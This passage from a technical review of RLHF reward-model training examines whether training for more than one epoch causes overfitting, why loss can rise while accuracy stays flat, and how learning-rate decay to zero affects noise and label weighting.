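Their Theorem 2.2 shows that for any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-armed bandit for which the fully fitted model's expected loss exceeds the true model's by an arbitrarily large amount, with probability at least 0.09. In the proof, each comparison has a 1/n chance of being between arms 1 and 3. This pair appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and that single comparison comes out wrong with probability above 0.26. Multiplying these two bounds gives the 0.09. The probability in the earlier example was 0.27 because that example assumed the pair was compared exactly once.

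The theorem describes a table of scores trained to convergence, which is very different from a pre-trained network after two epochs. The pair 1–3 has only 1/n of the weight in the expected loss, so with n = 1,000 the wrong margin must reach about 138 to raise that loss by 0.1. Plain gradient descent would never get there in practice, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. If the margin could move freely, reaching 5 would take about 56 times as much training as reaching 1. Adam reduces this slowdown because it rescales small gradients.

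In real preference data, most pairs have a single label, so the problem affects nearly the whole dataset instead of the one rare pair in the example. Zhu and colleagues note that adding more arms can bring the probability of failure close to 1. But a language model does not store a separate score for each answer, so an answer's score also depends on what the model has learned from thousands of similar answers. That learning can outweigh a bad label or, if the model has memorised the label, spread its effect.

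In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms, the held-out loss rose as training continued, as it did in their language reward models after one to two epochs. The simulation used one random seed and counted every pair equally, which gives rare pairs more weight than the theorem does. It shows that the mechanism can work at finite margins, but not how much of the overfitting in language models it explains. As a remedy, they propose softening the labels between epochs.

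### Why loss can rise while accuracy stays flat

Zhu and colleagues describe InstructGPT's finding as a worsening of held-out loss after one epoch. Loss can worsen without the model getting any more pairs wrong. Suppose that a reward model ranks 73% of held-out pairs correctly and gives every pair a margin of the same size, m. Its average loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.27m

At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.58, close to the lowest possible value. At a margin of 4, it is 1.10, although the model makes the same choices. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, so the better-than-chance model has a higher loss than that when its margin exceeds about 2.2.

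Further training can easily raise validation loss without making the rankings worse. Once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score lowers the training loss again without changing how the model ranks any pair, old or new. In one of Howard and Whitaker's three-epoch runs, validation loss rose in the last epoch while the ranking of the answer options kept improving. They argue that this isn't overfitting in practice if accuracy is what matters.

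That conclusion is less safe for a reward model, because policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Multiplying every score by four has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty coefficient β by four. Rescaling the scores can reverse a uniform change like this, but it cannot correct pairs that the model ranks wrongly because it memorised a bad label. Judging a second epoch therefore requires held-out accuracy as well as held-out loss.

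### Pre-training and click prediction

Repetition costs much less in pre-training. A formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to language-model runs in 2023, as Yan and colleagues report it, makes K epochs on a dataset worth

1 + 15.39 · (1 − e^(−(K−1)/15.39))

passes over fresh datasets of the same size. Two epochs are worth 1.97 fresh datasets and four are worth 3.73, so the first few repeats lose very little. Earlier research disagreed about this, and some of it found repetition harmful. Yan and colleagues found in their own pre-training runs that the number of useful epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, which the formula leaves out.

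A preference pair gives the model one target, often a noisy one, whereas a pre-training document gives it hundreds or thousands, because the model predicts every token. Preference datasets are also much smaller than pre-training datasets. If dataset size has the same effect as in pre-training, which nobody has established, fewer repeats should be enough to do harm.

Click-prediction models, which estimate whether a user will click on an item, show the opposite behaviour. Researchers at Alibaba reported in 2022 that their models became abruptly worse on test data at the start of the second epoch. They linked the drop to sparse features such as item identifiers, which have their own parameters but may appear in only a few examples. Those parameters are in much the same position as the score of arm 3. A reward model also learns from one noisy yes-or-no label per example, but it reads text, and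 the parameters it uses for one answer have been trained on many others.

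## What happened when reward models were trained for more than one epoch?

There is much less published evidence on extra epochs than the popularity of the one-epoch rule suggests. Three teams report that their reward models got worse when trained on the same labels again, while a fourth saw no significant loss of accuracy after five epochs. Only one of the four plotted held-out performance over several epochs. The others describe their results in a sentence or two, without numbers. Other teams chose a number of epochs without publishing a comparison, or cited earlier work for their choice.

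### Three reports of harm

The best-known report comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a six-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They write in an appendix that training for multiple epochs quickly overfitted the model, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". They don't give loss values or say how many epochs they tried or whether accuracy also fell, so readers can't tell how large the harm was.

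Zhu and colleagues, who devised the three-armed bandit example, came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They replaced the human labels with labels derived, through the Bradley-Terry formula, from the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. With ordinary hard labels, the loss on test data began to rise after one to two epochs.

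The simulated labels make this result easier to interpret because they follow the Bradley-Terry model by construction. The cause therefore can't be careless labellers or preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can't express. A single noisy label per pair seems to be enough to produce it. However, the experiment measured loss, not accuracy, and tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

In the same experiment, the loss kept falling when Zhu and colleagues softened the labels between epochs. However, they also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at the end of each epoch, because a badly softened label could damage the model. If they did this only in the runs with softened labels, as their reason suggests, it would account for some of the difference between those runs and the others, because a model that keeps returning to its best state cannot get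 steadily worse.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's language model of that name, describes the harm from a second epoch in the strongest terms. Its developers found that reward models tend to memorise their data, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch". They don't say how large these reward models were, how far performance fell, or whether "performance" means loss, accuracy or a benchmark score. To address the problem, they trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 better ones. They specify one epoch for the first stage and give no number for the second.

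Cohere trained on soft labels. If its developers were already using them when they saw the collapse, soft labels do not always prevent collapse when a model trains on the same data twice. This would not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, because their softened labels changed from epoch to epoch.

### Repeated answers within one epoch

A reward model can also train on the same answer repeatedly within a single epoch. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within one epoch when the developers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, which could spread eight updates on the same answer through the epoch.

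The labels from one ranking also overlap. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries about 18.5 bits of information, but it produces 36 pairs. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. A model that has trained on the first two pairs has therefore already received some of the information in the third, even if the third appears a thousand steps later.

When all the pairs from one prompt are in the same batch, the model learns from every pair in a single update, before it can memorise any of the answers. The change also reduced computation, because the model has to process each answer only once. Ouyang and colleagues report "much improved validation accuracy and log loss", again without figures.

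This is the only place where Ouyang and colleagues mention accuracy in connection with overfitting, so it matters for deciding whether repetition damages a reward model's rankings or just makes it overconfident. But their fix probably changed the number of training steps as well as the repetition. With 64 prompts in a batch, one epoch took about 519 steps. If the shuffled version used batches of 64 pairs, it would have needed between 3,100 and 18,700 steps, depending on how many answers the labellers ranked. The weighting changed too. The final loss averages over the pairs from each prompt, whereas in a shuffled dataset a nine-answer ranking counts six times as much as a four-answer one. Their explanation, repetition, is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

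A run can use every pair exactly once and still show the model the same answers many times, so anyone who trains on rankings has to check how the training code groups the pairs from each ranking.

### Reports of little or no harm

The main evidence on the other side comes from a study of why this kind of training makes answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on three datasets:

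| Dataset | Training pairs | Source of the labels | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy of always picking the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to general questions) | About 18,000 | People | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 100,000 | Upvotes on a website | 70% | 59.6% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 40,000 | Generated automatically | 80% | 63.1% |

They kept training each model until its held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. For a separate analysis of how the models learned, they trained for five epochs and report that accuracy still hadn't dropped significantly. This is a parenthetical remark in an appendix, with no figures for the fifth epoch and no mention of loss, so it is no stronger evidence than InstructGPT's remark.

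The analysis suggests a reason for the result. Singhal and colleagues averaged the margin the model gave each training pair from the second epoch to the fifth, and most averages were close to zero. Where the model was confident and wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer when the label favoured the shorter one. A model that had memorised its labels would have got those pairs right. These models seem to have memorised little after five epochs, so memorisation would have done less damage to their accuracy on new pairs.

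One possible reason is LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Singhal and colleagues used it for policy training and apparently for the reward models too. Training fewer parameters should make memorisation harder, but Singhal and colleagues did not run a comparison without LoRA.

*D2PO* (2024) describes a training method whose reward models start from just 1,600 labelled examples. Its developers allowed up to five epochs, selected the models on held-out data, and usually ended up with one to three. They explain that earlier work favours one epoch but that some of their runs took longer to converge. This wording is almost identical to Singhal and colleagues', so the two remarks should probably not count as independent judgements. However, the developers do seem to have chosen the number of epochs by testing, and their result shows that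 more than one pass can be best when the dataset is tiny.

Other teams trained for several epochs without reporting results for fewer. RLAIF (2023), a Google project that used labels from a language model, trained its reward models for two to three epochs, until the training curves levelled off. Training curves can't reveal overfitting because they include no held-out data. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on comparisons for one epoch and another as a classifier for four.

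*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces a preference model meant to handle circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which can't be represented by giving each option a single score. Versions based on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained for two epochs on Skywork, a preference dataset, while the experiments on circular preferences used 50 epochs. The paper gives no one-epoch results for comparison, so these runs provide little evidence about how extra epochs affect ordinary reward models.

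Outside language models, training a reward model for many more epochs can help. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) increased reward-model training from 300 epochs to 5,000 on simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. The resulting agents tended to succeed more often, both with the paper's own method and with the baseline. Like the Atari experiments, this result shows that reusing preference labels isn't always harmful, but it doesn't show how many epochs a pre-trained language model will tolerate.

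### What teams did in 2025

By 2025 some developers treated the one-epoch rule as settled. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a Bradley-Terry reward model with 70 billion parameters for only one epoch because such models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". They cite two papers for this. One introduced HelpSteer2, a dataset from largely the same NVIDIA team. The other is by Zhu and colleagues, who took InstructGPT's remark as their starting point. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and learned from simulated labels, so their paper doesn't establish that the rule holds at 70 billion parameters, though it may well do so.

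The settings that Wang and colleagues list as best are more informative than the citations. They saved the model every 50 steps, and the best Bradley-Terry checkpoint came at step 350. Each batch held 128 answers, or 64 pairs, so the model had trained on about 22,400 pairs by then. If the preference dataset was about as large as its companion dataset of written feedback, which has 40,821 pairs, this was a little over halfway through the first epoch. On this evidence, a second epoch would not have helped, and even the first was longer than necessary.

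Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model to answer yes or no when asked whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity. They limited this model to one epoch too, to keep the comparison fair. Its best checkpoint was at step 256, almost exactly the end of one pass over its 33,000 examples. The limit may have stopped the model before it reached its best point, so a second epoch would have been worth testing.

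They also used reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They allowed three epochs, but the best checkpoint came at step 170, which at 128 prompts per step is only about two thirds of the way through the first. The selected checkpoints suggest that both models performed best before completing one epoch, even though the generative model was allowed three times as many epochs as the Bradley-Terry model.

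*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, presents whether to train for more than one epoch as an open question. It calls one epoch common practice, citing six works that include InstructGPT, Meta's Llama 2 and the paper by Zhu and colleagues. It also cites four works that found strong results with two or more epochs, and one paper appears in both lists. The benchmark's developers therefore trained their own Bradley-Terry models for one, two and three epochs.

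The reward models were trained on two datasets, one with 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o and the other, Skywork, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. Training on only part of either dataset made the models worse, and combining both in full made them better. So even reward models that train on tens of thousands of pairs benefit from new ones. A second epoch takes about as much computation as adding the same number of new pairs, but it adds no new labels.

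### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

The reports differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify a single cause. The table lists each report's settings and kind of evidence.

| Source | Reward model | Training data | Labels | Peak learning rate | Reported result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6B | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | People | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Validation loss worsened with multiple epochs | Remark without figures |
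| Zhu and colleagues | 125M, 1B and 3B | Helpful and Harmless pairs | Simulated with a 6B reward model | 10⁻⁵ | Test loss rose after 1–2 epochs | Controlled comparison |
| Cohere | Not stated | About 4 million samples, then 350,000 | Soft labels from people and reward models | 4 × 10⁻⁵, then 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Performance collapsed on a second epoch | Remark without figures |
| Singhal and colleagues | 7B | 18,000 to 100,000 pairs | People, upvotes or automatic | 10⁻⁵ | No significant fall in accuracy after 5 epochs | Remark without figures |
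| *D2PO* | Not stated | 1,600 examples | Not stated | 10⁻⁴ | Usually 1–3 epochs chosen | Selection on held-out data |
| *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 2B and 8B | Skywork | Existing preference data | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 epochs used | Setting without a comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | 70B | About 40,000 pairs | People | 10⁻⁶ | 1 epoch allowed, best checkpoint about halfway | Convention cited from others, plus a checkpoint search |

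The two clearest reports of harm from extra epochs measured loss, while the main report of no harm, by Singhal and colleagues, measured accuracy. Both findings could be right, since loss can rise while the rankings stay the same. On noisy data, even mild overconfidence can make the loss worse than a coin flip's. For a model that ranks 61.5% of pairs correctly, as on WebGPT, and gives every pair the same margin, this happens once the margin exceeds about 0.95. Singhal and colleagues could have missed such a rise in loss.

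I would not expect this to explain everything, however.

InstructGPT's developers found that both accuracy and loss improved when they kept the pairs from each ranking together during training. The phrase "catastrophic collapse" also suggests that the model it describes became worse at ranking answers. None of the sources in the table reports both accuracy and loss after each epoch for the same reward model.

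**Amount of training and learning rate.** Longer training does not explain why some teams reported harm from extra epochs and others did not, either. Singhal and colleagues' five epochs on WebGPT took between 11,000 and 22,500 steps, depending on how their two processors shared the work. InstructGPT's single epoch took 519 steps at a similar learning rate, so three epochs would have taken fewer than 1,600. Singhal and colleagues reported no harm despite taking far more steps, although the batch sizes were very different.

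Ouyang and colleagues varied the learning rate on its own by up to 50% either way, and it made little difference. They don't report whether a much lower rate would have made a second epoch safe. That possibility matters for interpreting the other rows, because two epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁶, as in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, can move the parameters no further under Adam than one epoch at twice that rate.

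**Data size.** The reward-model reports don't show that larger datasets tolerate more repetition, although the theory and the pre-training results discussed earlier suggest that they do. *D2PO* sometimes chose three epochs for 1,600 examples, while Cohere, with millions of samples, warned against two. A likely reason is that a very small dataset gives the model too few steps to learn the task in one pass. At four examples per step, even *D2PO*'s three epochs take only 1,200 steps. None of the teams in the table reports varying the amount of data and the number of epochs together.

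**Source and noise of the labels.** Whether a person or a model supplied the labels doesn't seem to determine whether a reward model overfits. Overfitting appeared with both human and simulated labels, and Singhal and colleagues saw no significant fall with human, upvote or automatic labels. Their three datasets also differ in size and subject, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels. Zhu and colleagues came closest to isolating it by comparing hard labels with softened ones, though the doubt about restored checkpoints applies to that comparison.

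Noise also limits how much a second epoch could help. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Under the two assumptions about noise described earlier, even a perfect model could reach only about 84% (if all comparisons are equally hard) or 73% (if people guess on some of them). The reward models had nearly reached the lower limit, so if that limit is the right one, more training could hardly improve accuracy but could still reduce it.

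**Model size.** Zhu and colleagues varied only model size and found that overfitting began after one to two epochs across a 24-fold range. Beyond that range, models of similar size gave different results. InstructGPT's 6B model overfitted, while Singhal and colleagues' 7B models kept their accuracy. The number of parameters trained may matter more than the total, which would fit the LoRA explanation, but none of these teams compared LoRA with training all the parameters over several epochs.

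Adding an epoch can also change the learning-rate schedule. If the rate falls to zero at the end of the run, planning a second epoch keeps the rate higher throughout the first, so one-epoch and two-epoch runs differ before any label repeats. None of the reports, whether they found harm or not, describes how the schedule changed with the number of epochs.

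## What does lowering the learning rate to zero do for a reward model?

Preference labels are noisy, so each training step moves a reward model partly in a useful direction and partly at random. Lowering the learning rate to zero averages out much of the random part before training ends. In a single epoch, it also means that the last labels hardly change the model. Evidence from pre-training mostly favours lowering the rate to zero despite this drawback, but very little evidence comes from reward models.

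### Why a constant rate leaves noise in the weights

Consider a model with a single weight, w, and an expected loss of ½λw², which is lowest at w = 0. The curvature λ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side. At each step the program sees the true gradient, λw, plus random noise with variance σ². (This σ is a standard deviation, not the function σ in the Bradley-Terry loss.) With a learning rate of η, gradient descent gives

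w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w − η · noise

Each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by the factor 1 − ηλ and adds fresh noise with variance η²σ². After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance v of the weight stays the same from one step to the next:

v = (1 − ηλ)² · v + η²σ², which gives v = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

For λ = σ = 1, the variance v is about 0.053 at η = 0.1 and 0.005 at η = 0.01. The weight keeps fluctuating however long training continues, which adds ½λv to the expected loss.

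A small constant rate reduces this noise but slows progress. Covering 99% of the distance to the minimum takes 44 steps at η = 0.1 and 458 at η = 0.01. Progress is even slower where the loss is shallow. With λ = 0.1, 37% of the distance remains after a thousand steps at η = 0.01.

Annealing avoids most of this trade-off because the large early steps cover the distance, while the small late steps average out the noise. If the rate starts at 0.1 and falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, the final variance for λ = 1 is about 0.0044, slightly less than with a constant rate of 0.01. In the shallow direction, less than 1% of the distance remains.

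Reward-model training has this kind of noise even when the model is exactly right. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer B to answer A, and the model gives the pair the correct margin of 1. A label for B then produces a gradient of size 0.27 that raises the margin, and a label for A produces one of size 0.73 that lowers it. These gradients cancel on average, but the gradient from a single label has a standard deviation of 0.44. Averaging over a batch of 64 independent pairs reduces that to about 0.06. The noise does not fall to zero during a first pass, because every label is new.

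### In one epoch, the schedule also weights the labels

A label's place in the training order matters because a single epoch uses each label in only one update. The table shows how much of the run's total step size goes to the first and last tenths of the labels, ignoring warmup.

| Schedule | First tenth of the labels | Last tenth of the labels | Effective share of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
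| Constant | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Linear decay to zero | 19% | 1% | 75% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 20% | 0.2% | 67% |
| Cosine decay to 10% | 18% | 2% | 75% |

An average that gives some labels more weight than others is less precise than an equal average of the same labels. The effective share, in the last column, is the fraction of the labels that would match the unequal average's precision if weighted equally. With cosine decay to zero, the 92,858 pairs in the 2024 reproduction would correspond to about 62,000 equally weighted pairs.

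This calculation assumes that later steps do not undo earlier ones. That is roughly true where the loss is shallow but not where it is steep, and there a constant rate wastes far more data than annealing does. In the example with λ = σ = 1, an equal average of n labels would have a variance of 1/n. After 1,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.1, the weight has a variance of 0.053, which is only as precise as averaging 19 labels. Linear decay from the same rate is as precise as averaging about 225.

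A label's effect on the final weight equals the learning rate at its step multiplied by the shrinkage from every later step, so the first labels are not always the most influential. In the linear-decay example, the effect peaks about 100 steps before the end for λ = 1 and about 316 steps before for λ = 0.1.

Bergsma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in pre-training. They measured the loss of finished 610-million-parameter models on their training batches, in the original order. With linear decay to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the final phase. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses such curves to decide where to put high-quality data. In its tests on models of the same size, validation loss was lowest when the high-quality data went where the curve was lowest, including under linear decay to zero.

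A team that saves its best comparisons for the end of a run may therefore get little from them. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes the pre-training of a small language model, adding more curated data during the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point. Under cosine decay, the same change slightly lowered the benchmark score. The developers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt, but they have not tested this. The general recommendation is the title of another 2026 paper, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*. Cohere's two-stage reward-model training reduces the problem because the better samples come in a second stage with its own learning rate.

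### Data order and random seeds

Most teams shuffle their labels, so no type of comparison systematically comes last, but which labels get the large updates is still random. Stiennon and colleagues trained with several seeds because data order and the output layer's starting values affected their reward models, but they did not report how much the resulting models differed.

Annealing could increase or decrease how much the final model varies with the order of the training data. It gives some labels far more weight than others, which makes the order matter more. But it also removes the heavy dependence on the last few batches that a constant rate creates. Without a warmup, some of the largest updates come while the new output layer is still close to random, and the gradients that reach the rest of the model pass through that layer.

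The InstructGPT results give a rough idea of the size of the variation. Ouyang and colleagues got the 72.4% accuracy mentioned earlier by training reward models on four of five labeller groups at a time, with three seeds each time. Its 95% confidence interval is ±0.4 points. If that interval is for the average of the 15 models, the accuracy of single models had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. This includes differences between labeller groups, so the effect of the seed alone was probably smaller.

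Even a spread of this size can hide the effect of a schedule. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of ten seeds would score about 1.2 points above the average, and the best of three about 0.7. A team that compared its best run from ten seeds on one schedule with its best from three on another could therefore find a difference of half a point even if the schedules were equally good.

### The theory of decay to zero

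Earlier theory often recommended a constant rate, but it assumed that the user would average the weights from all steps of the run. In practice, people use the weights from the last step. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, analysed the last step directly. They studied convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, and set the rate at step t to

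η_t = D / (G√T) · (1 − t/T)

The expected loss of the final weights is at most DG/√T above the minimum, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best solution, G is a bound on the size of the gradients, and T is the number of steps. No method can give a better worst-case guarantee.

Linear decay does well because it has much the same effect as averaging the model's weights over training. The first gradient affects all the later weights, so it has nearly full influence on their average. A gradient from halfway through affects only half of them, so it has half the influence. Linear decay lowers the learning rate so that each gradient's influence on the final weights shrinks in the same proportion. In this worst-case analysis, the schedule is optimal partly because it gives the last labels so little influence.

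Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, calculated what a constant rate costs. With the best constant rate, the bound becomes

DG/√T · √(1 + H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)

The extra factor is about 2.8 for InstructGPT's 519 steps, 2.9 for 1,000 steps and 3.3 for 10,000. It grows so slowly that the theoretical case for annealing is almost as strong for a short reward-model run as for a long one. Starting from a pre-trained model doesn't change the factor, because a smaller D lowers both bounds by the same proportion.

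These are worst-case bounds for plain gradient descent on convex losses, so they do not predict that annealing will cut a reward model's excess loss to a third. But Schaipp and colleagues found that the bounds closely matched the shape of real loss curves from language models trained with AdamW. They also used the theory to predict that full linear decay would need about twice the peak learning rate of a schedule that stays constant for 80% of the run and then decays. They confirmed this by training a 124-million-parameter model, and full linear decay gave a slightly lower validation loss, 2.954 against 2.966.

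The theory can be compared with real validation losses only when the gap between training and test loss is negligible. Schaipp and colleagues point out that this condition holds for a single pass over fresh data. It may not hold during a second epoch over preference labels, so the theory supports annealing most directly when each label appears only once.

Defazio and colleagues also compared schedules on ten machine-learning tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each schedule. Linear decay matched or beat cosine decay on nine of them, and usually beat a constant rate by much more. Three of the tasks are especially informative for reward models:

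| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Constant | Cosine | Linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-style model | Perplexity | 20.20 | 18.65 | 18.60 |
| Object detection from a pre-trained network | 100 minus average precision | 65.43 | 61.00 | 60.98 |
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | Error (%) | 20.95 | 20.94 | 20.94 |

Object detection was the only task that started from a pre-trained network, and annealing helped there by more than four points. In click prediction, which shares reward modelling's noisy yes-or-no labels, the schedule made practically no difference. (Decay in proportion to 1/t, an older schedule, did much worse on that task, so the result does depend on the schedule being reasonable.)

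The same team tested eight smaller classification problems using logistic regression. A Bradley-Terry reward model in which only the output layer trains is also a logistic regression, on the difference between the two answers' internal representations. Training error under cosine and linear decay differed by at most about 0.1 percentage points on each problem. But the runs lasted 100 epochs, and training error alone doesn't show whether a model overfits.

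### Zero or 10% of the peak?

The choice between zero and 10% matters for reward models because InstructGPT used the higher end value and the 2019 code used zero. The most detailed comparison comes from Bergsma and colleagues, who pre-trained hundreds of models and tuned the peak rate for each schedule. For a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best validation losses were:

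| Schedule | To 10% of the peak | To zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 2.590 | 2.574 |
| Linear | 2.591 | 2.571 |

The best constant learning rate gave 2.711. Most of the gain therefore came from decaying the rate at all, a smaller part from decaying it all the way to zero, and very little from the choice between linear and cosine decay.

Decay to zero was not always better than decay to 10% of the peak learning rate. At only 2 tokens per parameter, it was worse at every peak rate Bergsma and colleagues tried on their 111-million-parameter models. At 200 tokens per parameter, it was 1.6% better. It was also worse when the peak rate was too low, presumably because the updates were already small and decaying to zero shrank them further. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that differences in training data per parameter explain why some earlier studies disagreed about decay to zero. They add that a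 team can easily conclude that one end value is worse if it keeps the peak rate it tuned for the other.

More recent pre-training results mostly agree. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports trials that changed the end of the learning-rate schedule in existing training recipes. The changes improved all 15 runs based on the OLMo-3 recipe and three of four based on Qwen3, but only one of eight based on Marin, whose learning rate already decayed to zero. The trials mixed changes in the schedule's shape with changes in the final rate, so they don't isolate the effect of reaching zero.

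The final learning rate can also change conclusions about other settings. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) tested a new schedule for weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The schedule's advantage was much smaller when the learning rate fell to zero than when it stopped at 10% of the peak.

The shape of the decay schedule seems to matter less. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, three schedules that all ended at 10% of the peak rate reached nearly the same validation loss. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small language model cheaply, found that longer decay worked better with higher peak rates and with longer runs. When the peak rate tripled, the estimated best share of the run to spend on decay rose from about a third to 85%.

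### What carries over to a reward model

Decay to zero does better in some pre-training runs and worse in others, and it is unclear which a reward model resembles. Judging only by the amount of data, it resembles the runs where decay to zero does worse, because 92,858 labels for 6.9 billion parameters is far below even 2 tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues themselves doubt that decay to zero is the best strategy when training data are scarce.

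But they explain the poor results at 2 tokens per parameter by arguing that a model has to move away from its random starting weights before noise becomes the main problem. A reward model starts from a language model that already represents much of what it needs, and only the output layer is random. If the other weights need to move only a short way, noise should become the main problem much earlier, which favours annealing.

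The part of their explanation that relies on weight decay does not give a reason to anneal a reward model. AdamW's weight decay gradually shrinks the contribution of old updates, over a period of roughly 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1, typical of their 610-million-parameter runs, that is 5,000 steps, so the schedule strongly affects how much each update contributes to the final weights. At InstructGPT's reward-model rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, the same weight decay would give a period of about 1.1 million steps, so it would shrink old updates very little in a run of 519 steps. Later gradients can still push the weights back, as in the one-weight example.

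The size of the benefit for a reward model is harder to predict from pre-training results. In the pre-training table, lowering the learning rate to zero instead of 10% of its peak reduced the loss by less than 1%. The same proportion of a reward model's loss of 0.58 would be about 0.004, which many teams would not notice.

### Evidence from reward models

The most direct evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who report that their reward model was not very sensitive to the learning rate or schedule. They found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% did no harm, but they give no figure for the schedule. They also don't list the schedules they tried, so it is unclear whether decay to zero was among them.

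Their learning-rate result does make it less likely that the end value has a large effect. Ending their cosine schedule at zero instead of 10% of the peak would reduce the total step size by about 9%, well within the range they found harmless. A constant rate with the same peak would increase it by 82%, which is outside that range. But total step size doesn't capture when the steps occur, and noise in the final weights depends mainly on the last part of the schedule.

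The finding also covers only one model size. Ouyang and colleagues report that 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates, while 175B models could reach a lower validation loss but were less stable. A larger reward model may therefore be more sensitive to the schedule than the 6B model they used.

Recent reports give more detail about peak learning rates than about schedules. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that NVIDIA built from a 72-billion-parameter language model. The report lists a batch size of 256, the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch, but no schedule. The developers tried longer training and found that one epoch worked best. If they stretched a decaying schedule to fit the longer runs, those runs differed in learning rate as well as in number of epochs.

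Wang and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, searched over learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for each scalar reward model, without naming a schedule. *RewardBench 2* tried 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, a twentyfold range. These searches suggest developers consider the peak rate more important than the shape of the decay. They may be right, but tuning the peak under one schedule doesn't show how another schedule would perform.

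### Does annealing limit overfitting?

Annealing mostly reduces the error caused by the weight wandering around the minimum, rather than by overfitting. In the one-weight example, the weight would wander even with an endless supply of fresh labels, where overfitting is impossible. Annealing would still lower the held-out loss because the final weight would be closer to the minimum.

A model overfits when it fits a limited set of labels as if they were the whole population. Suppose only ten labels carry information about some direction, again with λ = σ = 1. The value that best fits those labels differs from the true optimum with a variance of 0.1. If the model trains on them repeatedly at a constant rate of 0.1, its weight fluctuates around that value with an additional variance of about 0.05. Annealing removes the fluctuation but not the error from having only ten labels, so the model converges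 more precisely to the overfitted value.

Annealing can still limit overfitting by reducing how far the weights move. When a model memorises a single label, training on the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening that pair's margin, and a falling learning rate slows this down. A shorter run or a lower constant rate would also limit it. If a team raises the peak rate to suit the annealed schedule, as a fair comparison requires, much of this protection disappears.

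Annealing to zero should also stop the last few batches from having an outsized effect on a reward model. Those batches might contain hundreds of labels, some of which most people would dispute. When Bergsma and colleagues tested finished models on their own training batches, models trained at a constant rate or with decay to 10% fitted the last batches unusually well, while those trained with decay to zero did not. Annealing does much less about labels that the model memorised earlier, when the rate was high.

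InstructGPT's results suggest that annealing alone does not prevent overfitting when a reward model trains on the same labels for several epochs. The multi-epoch trials probably used the same kind of schedule as the final reward model. If so, the models overfitted even though the learning rate fell by 90%. Lowering it to zero would have reduced the total step size only slightly more.

Weight averaging can be used to test whether annealing helps by reducing noise or by preventing overfitting. A team could train one reward model with linear decay and another at a well-chosen constant rate, then average the second model's weights over the run. If the averaged model predicted held-out choices as well as the annealed one, noise reduction would explain most of the benefit. Bergsma and colleagues note that averaging usually helps less than decay in pre-training, so a small advantage for the annealed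 model would not by itself be evidence that annealing prevents overfitting.

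## What does lowering the learning rate to zero do in PPO training?

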